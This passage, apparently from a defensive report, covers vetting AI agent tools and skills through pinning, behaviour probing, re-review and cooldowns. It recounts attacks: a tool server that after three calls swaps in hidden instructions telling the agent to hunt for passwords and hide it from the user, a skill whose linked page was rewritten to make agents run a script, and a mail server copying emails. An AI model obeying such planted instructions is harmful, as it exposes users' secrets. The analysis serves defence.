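| Study | What could change | Period | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | A server's registry entry | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Bharti | The short description in that entry | 30 days | 3.3% |
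| *Same Name, Different Server* | Description, packages or address, for servers with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tool definitions | First release to latest | 54.6% of tools |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers to fixed test calls | 77 days | 7 of 59 tools |

Much of the disagreement comes from different denominators. Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out 12,743 servers that had published only one version. Counting them as unchanged lowers the share to 21%, close to Bharti's 19% after 89 days, although the periods differ. Liu and colleagues chose servers that worked when deployed, and these averaged 18 versions each, compared with about three across the whole registry.

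Many servers in the registry also don't work. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) picked 400 locally installed servers at random and tried to start each one once. Only 48.8% started, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed for other reasons. Abandoned servers don't change, and companies don't use them, so the components a company relies on probably change more often than the registry average.

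Remote servers can also stop working. Liu and colleagues tested servers on the hosting platform Smithery every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. A company that loses its invoice server may have to admit a replacement with little time for probation.

### Pinning, step by step

Pinning lets a client notice changed definitions without rereading them all. Under the basic rule in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the client records a fingerprint of the approved definition and asks for the user's approval again if the server later returns a different definition under the same name. A careful client would handle the invoice server as follows.

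1. When the company approves the server, the client collects all the text that the model will read. This includes each tool's name, description and input format, and the server's general instructions.
2. The client puts the text into a standard form and computes a fingerprint, or hash. This is a short code that will almost certainly differ if even one character of the text differs.
3. It stores the fingerprint, the server's address and a copy of the approved text.
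4. At every later connection, and whenever the server announces a new tool list, the client repeats the calculation before the model sees the text.
5. If the fingerprints match, work continues. Otherwise the client blocks the changed tool, or shows a person the old and new wording and asks for a decision.

The standard form in the second step prevents false alarms. When Bharti compared a scanner's stored fingerprints with the registry, 34 of 781 apparent changes were false because one program had stripped whitespace before computing the fingerprint and the other had not.

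A hostile server could offer a tool with the same name as one the agent already uses, such as `read_file`, and receive calls meant for the original. A client that records each tool's address, as in the third step, can tell the two apart. It would also have detected when any of Kraishan's 370 servers moved. Even within the registry, a name alone is a poor basis for approval. Bharti counted 778 times that a server disappeared and later returned, mostly with an identical entry but 43 times with a different one.

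Package managers pin each dependency by recording its fingerprint, and phones ask the user again when an updated app declares new capabilities. But MCP clients have no built-in way to detect a changed definition, and the specification doesn't require anyone to log tool calls, according to *ChainWatch* (2026). Separate programs fill part of the gap. *MCP-DPT* (2026) reports that one of them, MCP-Scan, checks pins and looks for suspicious descriptions.

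Most of the changes that a pin detects will be harmless. Kraishan's scanner found no obvious hidden instructions in any server, although it could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it fetched. If more than half of all tools eventually change, people who approve updates will see many harmless ones in a row, which is how approval fatigue begins. Asking for approval only when a tool gains new capabilities, as phones do, would reduce the number of requests, but it would miss a description that gained one hostile sentence and no new inputs, because a tool's wording alone can steer the agent.

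The client could instead show only the words that changed. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, this kind of comparison was associated with more careful approvals. A clerk who sees that the invoice tool's description now includes "also send the current ledger balance" can object to that specific addition.

Pinning also preserves whatever the company first approved. If the invoice server's original description contained a hidden instruction, the fingerprint will match every day and the instruction will keep working. If the supplier later removes the instruction, that change will set off an alarm. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the code behind the tool, so the operator could start returning a thief's account number without changing the description.

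The company can pin a server's code as well as its text only when the server runs on the company's own machines. Servers that somebody else runs are becoming more common. Afsar found that remote-only servers rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the registry between 14 July and 22 August 2026, overtaking those that users install locally.

### Repeating old questions

ProbeID, published by Chen and colleagues in October 2026, automatically checks whether a tool's behaviour has changed. When a tool joins, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid test calls, called probes, and records the answers. It later repeats some or all of the probes and compares the new answers with the old, ignoring details that always vary, such as timestamps. It scores each difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). If the average is too high, the agent can't use the tool.

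The researchers first replayed recorded calls to 59 tools from 16 real servers eleven times over 77 days. The servers' version numbers stayed fixed, but the answers from 7 tools changed by more than they had varied at the start. Three of these tools reported the weather, so their answers changed with it. Another recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and the difference in its answers grew from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 after 55 days. The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled the same versions, because a library the tools shared didn't fix the exact version of other software it depended on.

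None of these changes looked malicious. The last three show that pinning a package's version number isn't enough if its dependencies can change. A company can prevent such changes by recording the exact version of every dependency, but it can't stop a remote service from changing its responses.

ProbeID has to allow for chance when it uses only a sample of its probes. It accepts a tool if

average difference ≤ normal variation + √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2m)

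where m is the number of probes and δ is the accepted risk of error. With δ at 5%, the allowance is 0.24 for 32 probes and 0.06 for 512. A tool that always gave the same answers at admission, and now gives a completely wrong one to every twentieth question, has an average difference of 0.05. It therefore passes even with all 512. In a test on 22 local tools, the rule accepted 14 that gave altered answers to one question in twenty. A stricter version that needs no allowance when it uses every probe caught all of them, but it also refused every harmless update that altered an answer.

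The main experiment gave an agent 16 tasks that used tools from four servers. The researchers replaced those servers with versions that looked identical but returned some wrong answers. They then repeated each of the agent's calls on the original server to see which answers were wrong. The table shows single runs without ProbeID, with all the probes, and with a simpler comparison that checks only whether two answers match exactly.

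| | No check | Up to 512 probes per check | Up to 32 probes, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted calls | 93 of 1,476 (6.3%) | 20 of 1,159 (1.7%) | 22 of 1,138 (1.9%) |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 | 84 |
| Tasks with a corrupted call | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Probe calls | 0 | 126,428 | 8,412 |

Two tools accounted for all the remaining corruption in both checked runs, and more probes of the same kind would not have helped. One tool computed a property of a stored table of numbers, but the probes named tables that didn't exist, so the honest and hostile versions returned the same error. The other converted units in batches, and its input format limited ProbeID to seven distinct probes, none of which reached the altered conversions.

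To provide this protection, ProbeID refused 102 calls. In one task, it refused all seven calls that the agent made to the replaced server, so the agent had to manage without that server. The benchmark scored every task as successful, with or without ProbeID and even when tools returned wrong answers. Since 93 corrupted calls didn't affect the scores, the scores may not show whether the refusals left any tasks unfinished. If ProbeID refused an invoice lookup in a real company, a clerk would probably have to find the invoice by hand.

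ProbeID refused nothing in 269 checks of the honest servers, though many of these checks covered the same few tools. In another test, which used honest updates, it refused all 16 tools whose error messages had been reworded and 5 of 7 local tools whose answers had gained a field. Like pinning, probing detects change, but a person must decide whether the change matters.

The exact-match comparison cut the number of probe calls by more than 90% and protected about as well in its one run. Before that run, the researchers had made about 152,000 calls to the honest servers to record the right answers and measure how much they normally vary. A full check took less than a second for a typical local tool but about four minutes for a remote weather service. Probes also have to be harmless because each one actually runs the tool, and testing a payment tool with 512 probes would make 512 payments.

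Repeated questions would protect the invoice company only against certain faults. If the server began returning wrong amounts for most invoices, rechecking 32 old invoices would reveal it. But if a thief altered one account number among 2,000 suppliers, a random set of 32 suppliers would include the altered one only 1.6% of the time. Even when it did, one wrong answer in 32 would be well within ProbeID's allowance. The company would do better to compare every account number with its own records before paying. No set of questions would reveal a server that answers correctly but sells the questions to somebody else.

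### On every change, by calendar or by past drift

A registry or company can re-vet a component when its fingerprint changes, at fixed intervals, or more often if it has changed a lot before. Bharti's data can be used to compare these options for registry descriptions.

| Policy | Re-checks for about 19,000 servers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever a description changes | About 39 a day | New behaviour behind the same description |
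| Every server once a week | About 2,700 a day | Changes less than a week old |
| Every server once a month | About 630 a day | Changes less than a month old |
| The 5% that changed most in the past | About 950 a round | About 80% of known servers whose descriptions change, and all newcomers |

Past drift predicts future drift. Among servers present in both halves of the study, 13.8% of those that had rewritten their description in the first half did so again in the second, compared with 2.8% of the rest. But at one point in the study, only 613 of 12,193 servers had ever changed their description. A budget of 5% covers 609 servers, nearly as many as had changed, so the policy's choices beyond that budget are almost all guesses.

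Checking that 5% caught 19% to 22% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. About half of all the servers that changed had joined after the ranking, so the policy caught only around 10% of the total. Counting changes of any kind to an entry, it caught 26% to 29% of the known servers that changed.

Those figures describe ordinary suppliers. The ranking would probably do worse against an attacker, because someone who waits a year before striking has no history of changes. Reviewers would spend their time on honest projects that change often, and the attacker's component would be ranked with the stable majority.

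Checking on every change is more thorough and less work, because a computer compares the fingerprints and people review only the differences. Expiry dates are a poor substitute. Bharti examined 18,543 verdicts from a scanner that had judged each description once, and found that 747 (4.0%) referred to text that the registry no longer published. Only 13 of the 747 had passed their expiry date. In just over half of the cases, the verdict was out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. A company should therefore compute its fingerprint from the text that the reviewer saw, because the server may be sending different text by the time the reviewer clicks "approve".

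Calendar reviews are still useful because they give someone a chance to notice problems that fingerprints don't record, such as a supplier under new ownership or a component nobody uses any more. Reviewing 500 components once a year adds two cases per working day, which a reviewer who can handle 10 cases a day can just about fit in alongside 6.5 new components. Monthly reviews would add about 25 cases a day.

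The company also doesn't have to stop work every time a fingerprint changes. If the invoice server's definitions change, the host can return the server to read-only access until someone has compared the old and new definitions. If a package on the company's own machines changes, the company can keep running the approved version during the review. A remote server's operator decides which version everyone gets, so the company can only restrict access to that server or cut it off.

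### What the platforms re-check

OpenAI and Anthropic both run directories of outside components for their agents, and they treat later changes quite differently.

OpenAI used to require a new review for any change to a published tool. It stored the tool definitions as a reviewed snapshot, and developers had to submit a new version to change them, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*. A tool's behaviour could still change after approval, because calls went to the developer's live server, according to another thread, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. The process was slow enough that one developer, in *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, hesitated to make small improvements that might take another 90 days to get through review.

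OpenAI has since automated most of this. According to *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI scans each hosted server daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. If the scan flags a change to an existing tool, users keep the previously approved definition. A flagged new tool stays unavailable. Developers can appeal to a person, but OpenAI says fixing a valid problem and rescanning is usually faster. Changes to skills still need a new package with its own checks and review.

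OpenAI is pinning tools on the user's behalf, and most of the decisions about changes are automated. A correction can reach users within a day, but so can a hostile sentence that the scanner misses. OpenAI also evaluates each tool's changes separately, which could be a weakness, since SCAN-MCP found problems that appeared only when several tools worked together.

Anthropic lets developers change their hosted tools by deploying the update. A July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up the new tools the next time it connected. The current instructions omit that sentence but still don't require resubmission. Anthropic promises "initial and ongoing reviews" in its directory policy but doesn't specify how often they happen.

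Anthropic tests the tools of a "Verified" connector (its name for an MCP server in the directory) and checks that the connector meets its policy at the time of review. It warns that the label isn't a security audit, that the developer can change the tools afterwards, and that users should watch for unexpected behaviour. Developers can rewrite a tool's instructions to the model without waiting for an Anthropic reviewer, although they do have to wait for one when they edit the listing's icon or tagline.

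Anthropic treats plugins, which are packages of files, more strictly. Each new version goes through the same validation and security scan as the first submission, and users stay on the last published version if the new one fails. These files, like the skills that ClawHub rescans daily, are easier to control than a hosted server because the directory can hold a copy of them, whereas it can copy only the server's definitions.

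The user's own software decides how long an approval lasts, whatever the directory does. In *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that it offered only two choices, approving every single call or allowing a tool permanently, and asked for an approval that expired with each chat. GitLab asks for approval of every tool in each new session by default, so a changed tool comes up for approval again. But one line in its configuration file can approve all of a server's current and future tools.

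## Incidents in which trusted components turned hostile, and the case for waiting

A user who approves all of a server's future tools is trusting whoever controls that server later. In 2025 an attacker exploited this kind of trust with an email server. In 2026 another attacker tried something similar with a text-formatting server, and a security company ran a harmless version of the trick with a skill. These cases also help judge the simplest form of probation, waiting a few days before installing anything new.

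### An email server that changed after two days

The package postmark-mcp was an MCP server for sending email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Postmark had published its own code for such a server on GitHub, and someone else copied it and released it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The security company Koi, which exposed the fraud, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the package's developer a hidden copy of every email.

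Users first misplaced their trust when they installed a package that carried Postmark's name but came from an unrelated developer. Looking up the developer might have reassured them, since Koi found a real name and a profile full of legitimate projects. They misplaced their trust again by accepting updates automatically. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that users commonly let such servers run the latest version, so their email began leaking without any action on their part.

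According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September. Koi describes the package as something developers had come to rely on and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but this one had a record of only two days. A one-week trial with test messages and automatic updates would have included the malicious version. Anyone who checked the mail logs would then have seen copies going to an unfamiliar address.

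Koi's automated monitoring flagged the package because its behaviour had changed between versions. The public advisory, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. That prevented new installations, but copies already on users' machines could keep forwarding email.

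Nobody has published a count of the stolen emails. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox puts the total number of downloads at 1,643, so Koi's weekly figure is close to the package's lifetime total. Some of those downloads probably came from scanners and mirror sites, which send no email.

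### Three normal calls

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a malicious server that turned hostile without an update. The server offered to format and summarise text, and it counted the calls from each client. After the third call, it replaced its harmless tool definitions with instructions to look for passwords and access keys on the user's machine and to hide this from the user. Vetting at first contact would have been weak protection, because a short test would have shown only the harmless definitions.

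On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account opened 23 pull requests within about 75 minutes, proposing the server to unrelated software projects. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's settings, four pointed to a hidden local file, and two asked for a listing in a directory. When Fogel's team at Pillar Security reviewed the requests, 19 had been closed without being merged through GitHub and four were still open. Fogel doesn't explain why the 19 were closed, so we can't tell whether anyone had recognised the attack.

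Fogel reports no victims. The team confirmed the trigger by sending the server harmless text and by reading its source code, which a more careful attacker would not have left public.

An attacker can also raise the threshold with no extra effort. Suppose the invoice-lookup server turned hostile after 1,000 calls from the same client. At 50 lookups a day, the company would reach that point after 20 days. Pooling records with other customers wouldn't help. If 600 companies used the server at the same rate, they would together record about 600,000 clean lookups before it turned hostile to all of them at about the same time. By the rule of three, that record would support a failure rate below 1 in 200,000.

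Pinning handles this trigger well at any threshold, as long as the client compares the definitions each time it refreshes them. Fogel recommends it to client makers for this reason.

### A skill with borrowed stars

In June 2026, the security company AIR tested whether the usual signs of trust would stop a skill that could later turn hostile. According to The Hacker News, AIR wrote a skill that claimed to build landing pages with a Google design tool, then submitted it to a GitHub skill marketplace with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills. The maintainers merged it after a few days, and it appeared with the star count of the whole marketplace. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

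AIR also ran the skill through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh, and all of them rated it safe. The skill's files contained no setup instructions, only a link to a page that AIR controlled. At first the link led to the design tool's real documentation. Once people had installed the skill, AIR rewrote the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

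The stars and the clean scans failed as safeguards from the start, and the approval failed later because it covered a page that AIR could rewrite. Pinning the skill would not have exposed the change, because the skill's own files stayed the same. AIR ended the test by publishing an account of it, so the test does not show how long a real attack would have lasted.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR is launching a managed skill marketplace, so it benefits when existing marketplaces look unsafe. The method matters more than the count, because The Hacker News reports that real attackers had already spent months submitting clean skills and hosting the harmful part on an outside site.

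Companies can close much of this gap by copying any outside instructions into the skill before they approve it and blocking the agent from fetching others. They can then review and pin the instructions as a file.

AIR's pull request may have succeeded where the Deadbugz ones failed because it looked routine. It offered one plausible skill to a marketplace that collects skills, whereas the Deadbugz account sent a burst of similar requests to projects that had not asked for a text formatter.

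### How a cooldown works

A company can avoid some hostile releases by waiting for others to examine them first. On npm, a new release becomes available worldwide within seconds, and automatic update tools may install it before anyone has examined it. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one package within a day of its release.

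Under a cooldown, the installer ignores any release younger than a set age and uses an older one. If someone discovers that the new release is malicious and the registry removes it before the cooldown ends, the company never installs it. Debian Linux has long worked similarly. A new package first enters a section called unstable and normally moves to the next one, testing, after 2 to 10 days (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*).

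Cooldowns spread quickly in 2026. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026), a roundup of sixteen weeks of news, found that they had appeared in more tools than any other feature. *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Rust's package manager will offer one too. The delays vary widely. The code editor VS Code waits two hours before automatically updating extensions, while the security company Snyk waits 21 days before proposing an upgrade.

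In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default for Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates. Before that, projects had to set this delay, called a cooldown, themselves, and few did. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found cooldowns in 135 of 1,462 popular projects by the end of April. Seven days was by far the most common choice.

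### Ten attacks and 21 incidents

The case for these delays rests mainly on two small collections of past attacks. William Woodruff examined ten attacks on software packages in November 2025 and found that eight were discovered less than a week after the malicious release. A 14-day wait would have stopped all but one, according to the passage quoted in insanitybit's critical reply, *on dependency cooldowns* (2025). Woodruff's explanation is that attackers may spend weeks or months getting access to a package, but people usually notice a malicious release within hours or days. Willison adds that anyone who automatically installs updates on the day of release runs the greatest risk.

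Ten cases leave a lot of uncertainty. Even if Woodruff had drawn them at random from all attacks, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 44% to 97%.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* justifies the three-day default partly with a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026. This appears to be daniakash's review in *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, which covers the same number of incidents over the same period and includes many of the same examples. The table groups its cases by how long the malicious code was available.

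| Time available | Incidents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 hours | axios, Trivy, reviewdog, Solana web3.js, Ledger Connect Kit, ua-parser-js | 6 |
| One to two days | Nx, Ultralytics | 2 |
| About three to five days, or simply "days" | tj-actions, PyTorch torchtriton, Gluestack | 3 |
| Days to weeks, or varied | colors and faker, dependency confusion | 2 |
| Weeks to years | node-ipc, 3CX, event-stream, Codecov, Polyfill.io, SolarWinds, XZ Utils | 7 |
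| Not a malicious release | Log4Shell | 1 |

By daniakash's count, a seven-day wait would have blocked the 11 incidents in the first three rows, shortened the exposure in two more and had no effect on the other eight. GitHub chose a three-day wait, which would clearly have blocked only the first eight of those 11. The torchtriton attack lasted about five days, and the times for tj-actions and Gluestack are too close to three days or too vague to tell whether the shorter wait would have blocked them.

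The collection also slightly understates how well cooldowns work, as daniakash points out. Log4Shell was an unintentional programming error, and SolarWinds, 3CX, Codecov and Polyfill.io did not involve packages from a public registry. Without those five, a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of the remaining 16 incidents (69%), and a three-day wait at least 8 (50%).

At least one of the successes is doubtful, however. Both GitHub and daniakash count the attack on Ledger Connect Kit, a library for cryptocurrency wallets, as one that a delay could have stopped. But Nesbitt (2026), in *Unfinished Work in Package Security*, explains that applications fetched the latest version of the library each time they ran, so a delay on installing updates would not have protected them. The same may be true of many tj-actions users because, as insanitybit notes, an existing version label could point to new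 code without the user accepting a change.

The measured times are also rough. For the Nx attack of August 2025, daniakash gives about a day and Datadog about four hours. For XZ Utils, a compression library, insanitybit says detection took five weeks, while daniakash gives more than two years, which seems to include the time the attacker spent gaining the maintainer's trust. Neither disagreement changes the conclusion about a seven-day wait, but a company couldn't use these figures to choose between waiting 12 hours and waiting a day.

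### Attacks missing from the case series

Neither collection can include an attack that nobody has discovered. Suppose researchers know of 100 malicious releases, and people found 80 of them within a week. If another 50 are still undiscovered, a seven-day wait would have stopped 53% of the total, not 80%. The problem is worse for recent attacks, because a review written in November 2025 could include an attack from that summer only if someone had found it within a few months.

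Some malicious packages go undetected for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, that stole access keys for Amazon's cloud service from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024. By then users had downloaded it 37,100 times.

Broader collections of attacks are less encouraging than the famous cases, at least in older data. The malicious packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) had been available for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them, so a seven-day wait would have been far too short for the typical package. Detection has probably improved since then. *IntelliRadar* (2024) found about 4,500 malicious npm packages and 549 on PyPI that its sources had recorded on the day of release. But same-day counts leave out packages discovered later, and one campaign can inflate the counts by publishing hundreds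 of near-identical packages.

Famous incidents also tend to involve popular software. Developers download axios, a library for web requests, about 100 million times a week, and somebody noticed its malicious release within hours. GitHub published more than 6,500 advisories about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, so a list of 21 incidents over eight years leaves out nearly everything obscure, and most agent components are obscure. An advisory about postmark-mcp took nine days to appear, even though the package had enough users for a security company to write about it. A malicious skill with a dozen users and no comments could go unnoticed for much longer.

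Tanaka and colleagues state that their study isn't evidence that cooldowns prevent incidents, and that neither three nor seven days has been shown to be the best delay. They want future research to compare the delays that projects choose with the timelines of real attacks.

*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a gate between one company and the public registries. The gate blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones Jurković checked were normal releases of common tools. If many companies recorded which blocked releases the registries later removed, researchers could estimate how often waiting helps and how many safe releases it delays for each attack it stops.

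### Security fixes that arrive late

Waiting also delays bug fixes and patches for known security holes, and insanitybit objects that companies often can't tolerate that delay. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes the same objection and adds that age is a weak substitute for knowing whether a release is safe. Sonatype has an interest in the comparison because it sells a product that inspects new releases, but it accepts a short delay as one layer of protection.

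The size of this cost depends on a small number of urgent releases. Suppose that the company's 500 components produce 220 changes a month, that one release in 20,000 is malicious, that a successful attack costs 100,000 dollars, and that a week's wait stops half of the attacks. The expected benefit is then

220 × (1 ÷ 20,000) × 0.5 × 100,000 = 550 dollars a month

Most updates can wait a week without anyone noticing. But if one of the 220 fixes a fault that costs the company 100 dollars a day, delaying it for seven days costs 700 dollars and cancels the month's benefit.

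The usual answer is to exempt security fixes from the delay. Dependabot delays only ordinary updates. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay if the version a project uses has a known security problem. In Rust's design, a developer can override the delay by naming an exact version. Nesbitt likes this approach because it leaves no list of permanent exemptions to clean up later.

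Attackers could exploit an automatic exemption for urgent fixes. insanitybit suggests that an attacker who controls a package could publish a malicious version and then report a security hole in the previous one, so that people hurry to install the replacement. The exemption would then speed up the attack. Having a person review each urgent fix would reduce this risk but lengthen the review queue when delays do the most harm. Nesbitt would rather fund that review as a shared service than leave every project to work out its own exceptions.

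Maintainers sometimes release a security fix without labelling it as one, either because they don't yet know the bug is a vulnerability or because they announce it days later. Exempting labelled security fixes from the waiting period doesn't help in these cases, so a company that exposes a component to the public internet has more reason to choose a short delay than one that uses it only on internal files.

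### Letting other people go first

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns protect the people who wait only because somebody else installs the malicious release and gets hacked. Paterson doubts that a whole community could adopt such a rule.

The practical part of this objection depends on who finds the attacks. Suppose that when nobody waits, users find a malicious release after four hours on average, and that discovery time is inversely proportional to the share of users who install immediately. If half wait, discovery takes 8 hours. If 95% wait, it takes 80 hours, slightly longer than GitHub's three days. If 99% wait, it takes almost 17 days, and a seven-day cooldown no longer protects anyone. If automated scanners instead find the release in four hours by reading its code, it doesn't matter how many users wait.

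Monitoring catches some malicious releases, and people find others by accident. Koi's monitoring flagged postmark-mcp because of a change in the package, and scanning companies routinely examine new releases. But someone found the XZ Utils backdoor only because a computer was running more slowly than expected. Datadog points out that malicious code takes longer to discover if it doesn't run during installation. If everyone waits, cooldowns will therefore probably still help against crude attacks, but help less against subtle ones that people find by accident.

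Paterson would replace individual cooldowns with an *upload queue*. The registry would hold each new release for a few days before publishing it. Meanwhile, scanners could examine it, anyone could read a comparison with the previous version, and volunteers could try it. The registry would also notify all of the package's maintainers, who would notice a release that none of them had made. The queue would protect users without requiring them to configure anything. Companies in a hurry could pay for a faster human review, which would help fund the queue, but their releases would still have to pass the automated checks.

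The queue seems fairer, and it would also protect someone who installs a package outside a project's usual settings. But somebody still has to find the problem. If discovery depends on ordinary use and few volunteers run the queued software, the queue could release a malicious version unexamined after three days. The queue also gives the registry more work and more responsibility for what it lets through.

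Paterson wants to apply the idea to agents too. Soapstones, Paterson's project, is a public store where agents record how to do things, such as looking up exchange rates, for other agents to read. Each new entry waits for two reviews. Moderators look for malicious instructions, and the owner of the agent that wrote the entry checks that the entry contains no secrets, such as access keys. Two human reviews per entry may be practical for a small project, but a registry that gains tens of thousands of skills in three months would soon have a backlog.

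### Attackers who wait longer

Attackers can adapt to any fixed delay. insanitybit argues that Woodruff's figures reflect attackers who expect their targets to update quickly, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if most targets waited. Datadog likewise expects patient attackers to postpone the harmful behaviour until the waiting period is over, a tactic that also weakens any record of good behaviour as evidence that a component can be trusted.

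How much a delay hinders an attacker depends on who controls the package. In September 2025, an attacker tricked one maintainer into revealing a password and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which were available for roughly two hours. If every user had waited three days before installing new versions, the attack would have succeeded only if the real maintainer, other developers and every scanner had missed the malicious ones for that long. Programming the malicious code to act later wouldn't hide the release itself, and Paterson notes that in most such attacks the entire release was unauthorised.

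An attack is easier when the attacker owns the package, as the developer of postmark-mcp did, because he doesn't have to fear that a maintainer will notice the malicious release. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or a compromised build system.

A component can also change owners without changing its name. In 2018, a new maintainer of event-stream, a widely used JavaScript package, made it depend on a second package, and a later release of that second package attacked a cryptocurrency wallet. The attack went undiscovered for about two months. Nesbitt suggests that users could require a new review whenever a package's publisher or source code location changes. A company could combine this with a cooldown by waiting a week before installing an ordinary release and a month before installing the first releases from a new publisher.

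Attackers may also try to make a new file look old. PyPI now refuses new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). Without that rule, an attacker with a stolen password could add a malicious file to a release that people have trusted for a year, and the file might pass a check on the release's age. PyPI knows of no attack that used this method. Dependabot has a related weakness with GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for building software. Dependabot measures an action's age from the date of the underlying code change, so code written 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day check.

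### Delays that the software ignored

A cooldown protects a company only if the installer enforces it. In May 2026, a contributor to Nx, a set of tools for building software, installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old. The project had set a seven-day wait, but its old version of the package manager didn't support the setting and ignored it without a warning. The attackers stole credentials, which contributed to a malicious release of an Nx extension a week later. New versions of two JavaScript package managers, npm and pnpm, stop with an error when they find an unrecognised setting.

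Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had misspelled the name of its four-day delay setting, so Dependabot delayed nothing. Pins can fail in a similar way. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four major coding agents recorded which version of a plugin the user had pinned but didn't verify that they were running that version.

A company can easily test for such failures by publishing a harmless package of its own, trying to install it the same day, and checking whether the installer blocks it. Jurković's company enforces the delay at a single gate, which covers every employee whatever settings they use. Such a gate is especially useful with coding agents, which may install packages mid-task and outside the project's normal settings.

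### What waiting can do for an agent's components

Waiting suits components that arrive as released packages, such as skills and MCP servers that run on the company's own machines, but the usual delays may be too short even for these. The malicious version of postmark-mcp would have become installable on 20 September 2025 with a three-day wait and on 24 September with a seven-day wait, both before the public advisory. A 14-day wait would have kept it out until 1 October. One case is not enough to set a rule, but it gives some reason to wait longer for an obscure agent component than for a package with millions of users.

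The table compares a seven-day wait with other protections in the three cases.

| Case | Would pinning have helped? | Would a seven-day wait have helped? | Another way to limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Yes, for users who had pinned a clean version | Partly, by shortening the exposure | A mail gateway that accepts only approved recipients |
| Deadbugz | Yes, if the client compared definitions after the third call | Only if other users had triggered the change and reported it | Keeping passwords and access keys out of the agent's reach |
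| AIR's skill | No, because its files never changed | No, because AIR changed the page after installation | Blocking downloads from sites nobody has approved |

Limits on access could have reduced the harm in all three cases, but they also have drawbacks. For example, a sales team that writes to new customers every day could not use a short list of approved recipients.

The company cannot hold back a new release of a remote server, because the operator can change what the server returns without triggering a review, as Red Hat (2026) points out. If the company waited a week before connecting to a new remote server, it would still receive whatever the operator was running when it connected. At most, the wait gives other customers time to find problems that are already there.

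Elapsed time does not affect a trigger that counts uses. If the company leaves the Deadbugz server unused for a year, its counter for that company stays at zero. Once three calls have been made, the fourth request for definitions is as dangerous as it would have been on the first day. The trial therefore has to include real calls. It also has to resemble later use closely, because the trigger could instead be a large payment, a particular customer's name or the end of the financial year.

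For the invoice-lookup server, which an outside firm runs, the company might require at least 60 days and 3,000 supervised lookups, for example, before allowing it to write data. During that time, the client would check the tool definitions for changes after every refresh, and a clerk would compare a sample of the answers with the original invoices. An operator who knows both minimums can still turn hostile once the server has met them, so the payment software should keep comparing account numbers with the company's own records after that point.
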